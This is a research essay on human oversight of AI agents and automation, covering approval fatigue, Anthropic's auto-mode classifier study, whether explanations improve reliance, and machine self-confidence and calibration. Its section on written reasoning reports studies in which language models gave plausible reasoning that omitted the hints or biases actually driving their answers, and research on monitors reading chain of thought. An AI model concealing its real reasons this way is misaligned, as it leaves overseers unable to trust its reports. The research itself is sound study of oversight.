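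Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step.

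This is plausible, but interruptions are an uncertain measure of checking. By Claude's own classification, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of cases). In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing the default setting to suit themselves. People who disliked the agent's work may also have left before they reached 750 sessions.

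Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of how well people check. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

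For the test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a special environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
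|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

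The study probably underestimates how carefully people check their own work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the classifier. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work.

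In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary ones. At these rates, if 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified. But after a false alarm, the agent can usually try again without needing a person's attention. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when an error could damage critical infrastructure. People are more likely to review such actions carefully if they aren't also approving dozens of routine commands.

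### Trust or tedium

People may stop checking because they trust the machine, or because checking is tedious and seldom finds anything. Ullrich and colleagues' experiment seems to support the first explanation. They asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. As the robot kept working, participants' trust rose quickly and they checked less often.

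However, every successful feeding also gave participants another reason to think that the boring drive would be wasted. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that using a machine may be "mindless" behaviour and not a sign of trust. It is easy to underestimate how much time checking takes. If a programmer spends 20 seconds reading each request and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, she will read for more than five and a half hours for each dangerous request she finds. She might stop reading carefully even if she didn't particularly trust the agent.

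Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual commands but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the contrast suggests that people who routinely approve commands can still examine the same agent's work closely when they have a real decision to make. General trust in the agent can't easily explain the difference. Part of the difference may be that people reject plans over matters of taste, which rarely come up with a single command.

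Neither explanation fully accounts for the complacency experiments. People with the less reliable constant system had little reason to trust it, and checking would have revealed a missed malfunction every minute or two, yet they still checked poorly. They checked well when they had no other work, which suggests that the demand on their attention mattered. But people with the alternating system had the same other work and still found most of the malfunctions, so habit probably matters as well.

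Anthropic's test can't separate the effect of trust from that of tedium, because testers who had seen 50 requests had both watched the agent do more acceptable work and done more dull reading. A better experiment would have one group approve 50 safe commands and another only watch the agent carry out the same 50, then show both groups the same dangerous request. Both groups would have the same evidence about the agent, so they should catch the dangerous request about equally often if trust is the main cause. If tedium is the main cause, the group that only watched should catch it more often, provided that watching was less tiring than approving.

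A second experiment could keep the work the same and vary only people's trust in the agent. Everyone would approve 50 identical commands, but some would first read credible evidence that the agent was reliable and others that it often made mistakes. The experimenters would need to measure trust just before the dangerous request to confirm that it differed between the groups. If the groups then caught the danger equally often, warning people about an agent's mistakes would be unlikely to make them check more carefully, and reducing the number of routine requests would be a more promising remedy.

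## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a machine?

An explanation can make people trust a machine more without helping them decide when to rely on it, and it can do both without being true. People who argue that machines should explain themselves tend to treat trust, better decisions and true explanations as the same thing. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The loan officer may find the recommendation more convincing without getting better at spotting the applications the software gets wrong. The software may also have based its recommendation on the applicant's postcode and not on income at all.

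### How much explanations raise trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It found an average correlation of 0.196 (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The estimate came from a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from study to study.

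Squaring the correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust gives the share of variation they have in common, about 4 percent. If both follow a bell curve and you pick two users at random, the one with the more explainable system will also be the more trusting about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The result is less settled than the narrow confidence interval suggests, because the interval describes only the average across studies. Atf and Lewis attribute 78 percent of the variation in results to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in a single setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. This variation isn't surprising, because the studies covered heatmaps, written explanations and interactive dashboards, and measured trust with questionnaires, interviews or observation.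 The direction of cause is also uncertain in any study based only on people's opinions, since someone who already trusts a system may rate its explanations more highly.

Other facts about a system can matter more than its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculation did little to change their view of the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

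A more basic problem with asking whether explanations raise trust is that a good explanation should sometimes lower it. Suppose one system is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent. Without explanations, people expect 75 percent from both. Explanations that let them see the difference would move their expectations to 90 and 60. Average trust would still be 75, so a study that measured only the average would show no effect. Explanations that were merely persuasive might move both expectations to 90. The study would show a gain of 15 points, even though people would badly overtrust the weaker system.

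In their survey *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) excluded any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation and ignored how good the system was. Their search found more than 1,000 papers, and they kept 96.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

An early experiment, published by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, showed that an explanation can both help and harm. Students used an automated detector to help them judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. At first they thought the detector was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was good, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the detector more, even when this was unwarranted.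 The explanation helped them excuse the detector's errors without necessarily helping them spot those errors.

Later experiments with AI seemed more encouraging, because people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people picking out fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done better by leaving the decision to it. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand the explanation.

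Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people would gain nothing by blindly agreeing with it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation: a highlighted passage for the reviews, or a short written argument for the logic questions.

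On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time. Adding an explanation made that 88 percent, not a significant difference. The other two tasks gave the same result, and explanations prepared by a person did no better than the AI's own.

Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer in both cases. The average hid these opposite effects, and the harm is easy to miss when the AI is rarely wrong. If an AI gets 84 of 100 reviews right, an explanation that raises people's accuracy on those by 2 percentage points adds about 1.7 correct answers. If it also lowers their accuracy on the other 16 by 10 points, it removes 1.6, so the total hardly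 changes.

The book reviews were an exception. There, highlighting the reason for the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People easily recognised most of the AI's mistakes about books, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. They attribute the failure of explanations to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments to the effort of reading them, which was about as much work as doing the task. They tested the idea with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. The AI was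 normally right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not measurably in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a 50 by 50 maze is tiring, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly quick. The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it square by square. In a follow-up with 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted the wrong exits.

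As the theory predicts, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five. At the higher rate, someone who always accepts its answer earns an average of 40 cents a maze and someone who checks perfectly earns 50, so checking is worthwhile for anyone who would do it for less than 10 cents. At the lower rate, checking adds at most a fifth of a cent.

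The experimenters tried to keep trust from affecting the comparison by giving people no accuracy figures and, after the training rounds, no feedback. People with the same AI and the same experience of it still checked more when checking was easier or paid better. This is some evidence that people stop checking because it is tedious, as well as because they trust the machine.

A route through a maze is an unusual explanation, however, because it proves the answer. Anyone can check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A highlighted phrase in a beer review can't confirm the machine's answer in this way, since the reviewer may change his mind in the next sentence. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer review study, have since argued that explanations rarely improve joint decisions unless they let people verify the advice. This view fits the results better than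 the simpler one that explanations either work or don't. If they are right, explanations will probably help least with predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, because nothing available at the time can prove a prediction right.

Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this. One group had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose one ingredient to swap for another to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave its reasons. It recognised the right ingredient to replace in 75 percent of the meals. The table shows how often people found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

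| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a step to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the extra step reduced the share of people who accepted its choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 percent. The share who accepted its complete decision, which included the replacement, fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could have been chance. People with no AI still did much better on these meals than either group that had one.

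Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people who had to think first did slightly worse on the rest, at roughly 67 percent compared with 72. They had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so it might be acceptable in a hospital but not on a recipe website. No group saw the AI's suggestions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show what the explanations contributed.

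Participants who trusted the AI more, or who said they would like to use it often, did worse on the meals it got wrong. A company that chose between these designs by asking its customers would probably pick one that led people to accept more of the AI's errors. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others, though they may need prompting least.

### Three levels of transparency

Operators need to know what a machine is doing as well as whether its latest answer is right. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency for operators, which follow the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). The last column of the table applies the levels to Ruth's helicopter, which turned away from the valley while carrying blood to a field hospital.

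| Level | The machine shows | What Ruth would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current state and plan | It is turning towards the ridge to deliver the blood by the other route |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | One sensor picked up a radar signal in the valley at 14:31 |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | It expects to arrive at 15:10, ten minutes late, and can't tell whether the radar is hostile |

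In 2016 Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the levels on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. Its first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Each person worked with level 1 alone, with levels 1 and 2, and with all three. People performed better and trusted the agent more as it showed more information, while their response times and workload did not increase.

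This is better evidence for explanations than a rise in trust alone would be. Someone who accepted every first plan would have been right in only five missions out of eight, so people could do better only by recognizing which plans to reject. The display helped because the operator had information that the agent lacked. If an agent shows that it chose the fastest plan, an operator who knows that the commander cares more about staying hidden can see at once that the plan is wrong. An operator without such extra information would have less to gain from the display.

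Explanations can help people judge a machine's advice, but too much information can make them worse at it. Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had people supervise a convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. People were less likely to accept the suggestions uncritically when the agent gave its reasons, but they became more complacent again when it added ambiguous information. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a similar result from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. A display for an operator with 90 seconds to decide should probably show only the few facts that could change her decision, and leave the rest for afterwards.

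### Explanations from language models

A language model can supply a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how such explanations affect reliance by having 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. They varied whether the model's answers were correct and whether they came with explanations or links to sources. As with the beer reviews, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect.

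People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation linked to sources or contradicted itself. Both findings fit the idea that explanations help when they make answers easy to check. A source lets the reader compare the answer with something the model didn't write, and a contradiction means that at least one statement is false. But readers can't count on contradictions, because a model that gets better at writing consistent explanations will give them fewer such clues, unless its answers improve at the same pace.

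In another 2025 experiment, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even though the longer versions were no more accurate. People were apparently treating effort as a sign of quality. That is a reasonable guess about a colleague, who has to spend time on a long answer, but generating an extra paragraph with a model takes almost no extra effort.

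Research has not yet clarified much about how explanations affect trust. Explainability was by far the most common subject in the review by Abramson and colleagues, covered by 20 of its 33 studies, about five of which used conversational AI. Some found that heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced the AI, increased trust and reliance in complicated visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down, made the task more demanding or left trust unchanged. Most of these studies relied on self-reports, so they provide little evidence about whether people made better decisions.

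### Whether written reasoning is true

In many of these experiments, the researchers wrote or designed the explanations themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues made every highlighted route match the AI's suggestion so that faulty explanations would not confuse the results, but in real systems an explanation is not guaranteed to match what the AI suggests.

Current language models often write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text one fragment at a time, through a calculation that the text does not show, even though the text reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Training mostly rewards correct answers and writing that people approve of, and a model can produce both without describing its calculation accurately.

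However, the model can use its written steps as working memory, much as a person uses paper for long division, because each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. When a problem is too hard to solve without those steps, the text must contain some of the information the model uses. It can still omit an influence that needs no written steps, such as a preference for a particular answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models picked up the pattern and began to choose (A) when it was wrong. Across 13 kinds of task, this and similar biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percent. In their written reasoning, the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the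 bias.

Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason in writing. The researchers asked each question twice, once with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

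Those models are now old, but the newest evidence suggests that visible reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models. They found that many of the properties that let an overseer catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its researchers measured how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write, though they call both measures imperfect.

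Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. It also found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, open to this kind of monitoring, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a long text can reveal a lot about a model's plans even if it omits one of the reasons for its answer. But finding nothing suspicious is less reassuring than it would be if the reasoning were complete.

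How much the truth of an explanation matters depends on what people want it for. If a model proposes an exit from a maze and draws a valid route to it, the exit is right even if the model guessed it and worked out the route afterwards. But if the loan officer's software refuses an applicant because of a postcode and gives income as the reason, the applicant may get a better-paid job and be refused again, and the officer will wrongly expect the software to treat two applicants with equal incomes alike. Anyone who wants to predict what a machine will do next, or to learn whether it is pursuing the wrong goal, needs a true account of what drives it, which is the hardest kind of explanation to check.

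### People misreport their own reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't reliably explain their own behavior. If they are right, the lack of a true explanation need not be a greater barrier to trusting machines than to trusting people. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

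This closely resembles Turpin and colleagues' finding that position influenced the choice but the explanation gave other reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often give a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, rather than finding their reasons by looking inward. An onlooker with no access to their thoughts would often give the same theory. The theory is right when the plausible cause is the real one.

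Other psychologists thought this went too far. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud while solving a problem can report fairly accurately what they are attending to, and that errors arise mostly when people explain themselves afterwards or are asked about something they never attended to. Similarly, a model's written reasoning seems to be most informative about the steps the model needs to write down, and least informative about influences that affect its answer without going through those steps.

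People have long trusted doctors, pilots and loan officers whose accounts of their own judgements were partly invented. It would therefore be inconsistent to refuse a machine only because it can't explain itself truthfully while accepting a person with the same fault and a worse record.

A false explanation may still mislead people more when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a colleague. If a colleague gives the wrong reason for a decision, listeners can often guess the real one, because they know how tiredness, vanity or the end of a shift affects people. They have no such knowledge of language models, and few would guess that a model chose (A) because the earlier answers were all (A). They therefore have less to check a plausible but untrue explanation against.

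A machine's explanation is much easier to test than a person's. Turpin's team showed what had driven the models' answers by asking the same question again without the pattern. An auditor can give the bank's software the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and repeat this for 10,000 applicants. A human loan officer would remember the first version and soon work out what the auditor was looking for. Such tests can reveal influences that are not apparent from the software or its explanations, but only if the auditor thinks to test the postcode and the bank gives her access. They are also of little use to someone who has only a few minutes to decide on a single application.

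## Can machines recognise and report their own limits?

Machines can recognise some of their own limits, but the people who rely on them don't always find out. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* detected that it had lost its satellite signal, but the officers never noticed.

The term "machine self-awareness" covers several abilities, and engineers build and test each one differently. The table separates four of them, using Ruth's helicopter on its way to the field hospital as the example.

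| Ability | What the machine detects or estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring its own faults | Whether a part has failed or is producing bad data | The two navigation systems disagree by 600 metres |
| Noticing unfamiliar conditions | Whether present conditions differ from those of its training and tests | The helicopter is flying through snow, and all its test flights were in clear air |
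| Estimating the chance of being right | How likely an answer or a plan is to succeed | The planner gives the ridge route a 90 percent chance of success |
| Reporting internal states | What is happening in its own processing | The helicopter reports that the radar signal made it turn, and this is true |

A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. A helicopter with no faults may still fly into weather that nobody tested it in. A language model may estimate quite accurately how likely its answer is to be right and still give a false account of how it reached that answer.

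### Detecting faults

Machines usually detect a fault by comparing two measurements that should agree. If they differ, something has failed, but the machine needs a third measurement to work out which one to reject. The comparison is useful only if the measurements are independent. The *Royal Majesty*'s alarm did not sound because the two positions it compared were not independent.

Robots also depend on assumptions that no single sensor checks, such as that the wheels are gripping the floor. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues describe a method in which a robot tracks whether its assumptions hold and uses the results to judge its performance before, during and after a task.

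*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out several difficulties with checking assumptions one by one. A sophisticated robot depends on a huge number of them, and checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. A false assumption may also change the odds of success without making failure certain.

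A robot's estimate of its own chances of success can be wrong too. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second program that estimates whether the first estimate is correct. The second program can help if it uses information that the first one missed. If both depend on the same faulty camera, they will probably both be wrong, as the two positions on the *Royal Majesty* were.

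Engineers can test a machine's fault monitoring by deliberately causing faults, then counting how many the machine detects and how often it raises a false alarm. This tests only the faults the engineers thought to cause.

### Self-confidence scores for robots

In 2015 Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues proposed that an autonomous system should show its operator how confident it is of achieving its goals. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, call this proposal the beginning of work on machine self-confidence. Hutchins and colleagues designed the Trust Annunciator Panel to display this confidence, but according to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), experts had to assign the values beforehand for every situation the machine might meet.

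Matthew Aitken, Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and others at the University of Colorado then looked for ways to have the machine calculate the values itself. Their framework divides self-confidence into five factors:

- **Alignment with the user's intentions:** whether the machine has correctly turned the user's wishes into goals.
- **Model validity:** whether its model of the world matches what actually happens.
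- **Solver quality:** whether the shortcuts it uses in planning are good enough for this task.
- **Expected outcome:** whether its plan is likely to produce results the user would accept.
- **Past experience:** how it and similar machines have done on similar tasks.

An experiment by Conlon and colleagues shows how a robot can calculate the expected outcome of a task. Their simulated robot crossed a grid with obstacles, debris and craters. It lost 1 point for every move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. Before each task, a program simulated the journey 100 times.

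Suppose the robot reaches the goal in 30 moves in 80 of 100 simulations, scoring 70 each time. In the other 20, it falls into a crater on its tenth move and scores −110. If the user will accept any score above zero, the average gain is 0.8 × 70 = 56 and the average loss is 0.2 × 110 = 22, so gains outweigh losses by about 2.5 to 1. The program converts this comparison into one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. The result also depends on the user's standard. If the user needed at least 75 points, all 100 simulations would count as failures.

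Israelsen and colleagues measure solver quality by comparing a robot's planner with a more thorough one that engineers trust. They tested the measure on a simulated vehicle delivering doughnuts while a pursuer tried to catch it. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked between 6 and 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and only those that looked 22 or 28 moves ahead matched it. A planner that looked one move ahead came closer to matching it than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead, possibly because a little foresight made the vehicle hesitate. An engineer would be unlikely to guess this, so having the machine run the comparison for each new map has some value.

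The other factors are harder to calculate. Israelsen and colleagues know of no straightforward way to check whether a machine's description of a task includes everything that matters to the user. The factors also affect one another. If the planner has not finished its calculations, the score for expected outcome will be poor, and a user who sees only that score may think the cause is a difficult road.

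The most serious problem is that a robot may judge its own abilities using the same faulty information that causes it to fail. If its map leaves out craters, a robot that simulates its journey will predict success every time. Israelsen and colleagues liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to see that they lack it. They therefore want engineers to check the robot's predictions against its results.

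One way to measure how well a robot predicts its own success is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a robot predicts a 90 percent chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds on nine, its score is (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81)/10 = 0.09. If it succeeds on only five, its score is 0.41. Lower scores are better, but a robot can score a perfect zero without being good at the task if it always fails and always predicts a zero percent chance of success.

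### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

In January 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA (2019) said that autonomous systems couldn't give people real-time feedback when a change in weather or lighting affected their competence. This is a form of a problem that the Defense Science Board had already listed as a barrier to trust. Field (2019) gave the example of a passenger who could choose the driverless car that performs better in rain if the cars could communicate their abilities. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

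In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) report results from a system that BAE Systems built for the programme. They used a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They generated 80,000 images, including scenes in rain, in snow and at night, and trained the network on half of them. A second program learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy, so it could compare each new image with the training images and predict how well the network would do.

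The second program also sorted patterns of activity inside the network into groups, which Planer and Sierchio call strategies. If the network responds to a dark scene with a strategy it normally uses only in sunshine, it is probably using the wrong one, and its distance estimate deserves less trust.

DARPA had the developers measure four things.

| Measure | What it tests | Result in simulated driving |
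|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the program identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the range of likely ones |
| Fidelity | Whether performance falls in the predicted range | 80% with a simple summary of conditions, 99% with full detail |
| Reliability | How often the system meets the operator's requirements | No figure published |

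The program predicted performance best when it used all the detail it had learned, but a driver or commander may have time only for the simple summary. The results also come from a simulator in which the researchers chose the weather, so they are weaker evidence about conditions that nobody thought to simulate, which are the ones where people most need a warning.

Another method is to watch for surprises. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), a delivery robot compares what happens with what its model predicted, and recalculates its confidence when the two differ too much. This method led to significantly better performance than the baseline methods, and detected when a task had become easier as well as harder. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* notes that a robot may need to reassess its confidence because of damage or new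 orders as well as new surroundings.

Both methods work only if the change is visible in the machine's data. The altered picture of a turtle that a classifier labelled a gun looked like an ordinary turtle to people, and a program that checks for unusual weather would not flag it. Unfamiliar conditions are also often harmless, so a very sensitive detector would produce many false alarms, and people would learn to ignore it.

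### Confidence calibration

A machine's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the machine is right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be correct. Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of the person using the machine.

Researchers often measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

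ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

N is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. Suppose a machine gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95 percent and gets 90 percent of them right. It gives another 400 with an average confidence of 60 percent and gets 50 percent of those right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

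A machine can be perfectly calibrated and still not help its user find mistakes. If it is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence in every answer, it has no calibration error, but the user cannot tell which answers to check. For that, the user needs the machine to report lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. It flags the 150 cases in which it has least confidence.

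| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a person checks the flagged cases and corrects every mistake in them, 20 errors remain among the other 850, or 2.4 percent. If the machine had flagged 150 cases at random, they would have contained about 15 errors, leaving about 85 among the other 850, or 10 percent, the same rate as before. The flags also make checking less tedious, since more than half of the flagged cases are wrong.

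Researchers call this ability discrimination. They often measure it by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The machine in the example would score about 0.86, counting ties as half.

### What language models know and what their users think they know

A language model generates an answer by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers can use these probabilities, which users normally don't see, to measure the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a short answer, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability it gives to "true".

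*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. In its experiments, 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

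| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations did so only slightly better than chance. On the exam questions, they also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information that the probabilities held about the models' limits.

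The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with these phrases. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, the researchers selected the cases where the two already matched. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

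But the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most had no specialised knowledge of the subjects. When participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right only 33 percent of the time, while the model's had been right on 39 percent of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one, for example by looking it up or asking an expert.

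In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions. When a simulated AI search engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves.

A machine's stated confidence may also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this could continue after the AI was no longer involved. An overconfident machine could therefore make its users overconfident too, which could undo some of the benefit of reporting confidence.

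### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

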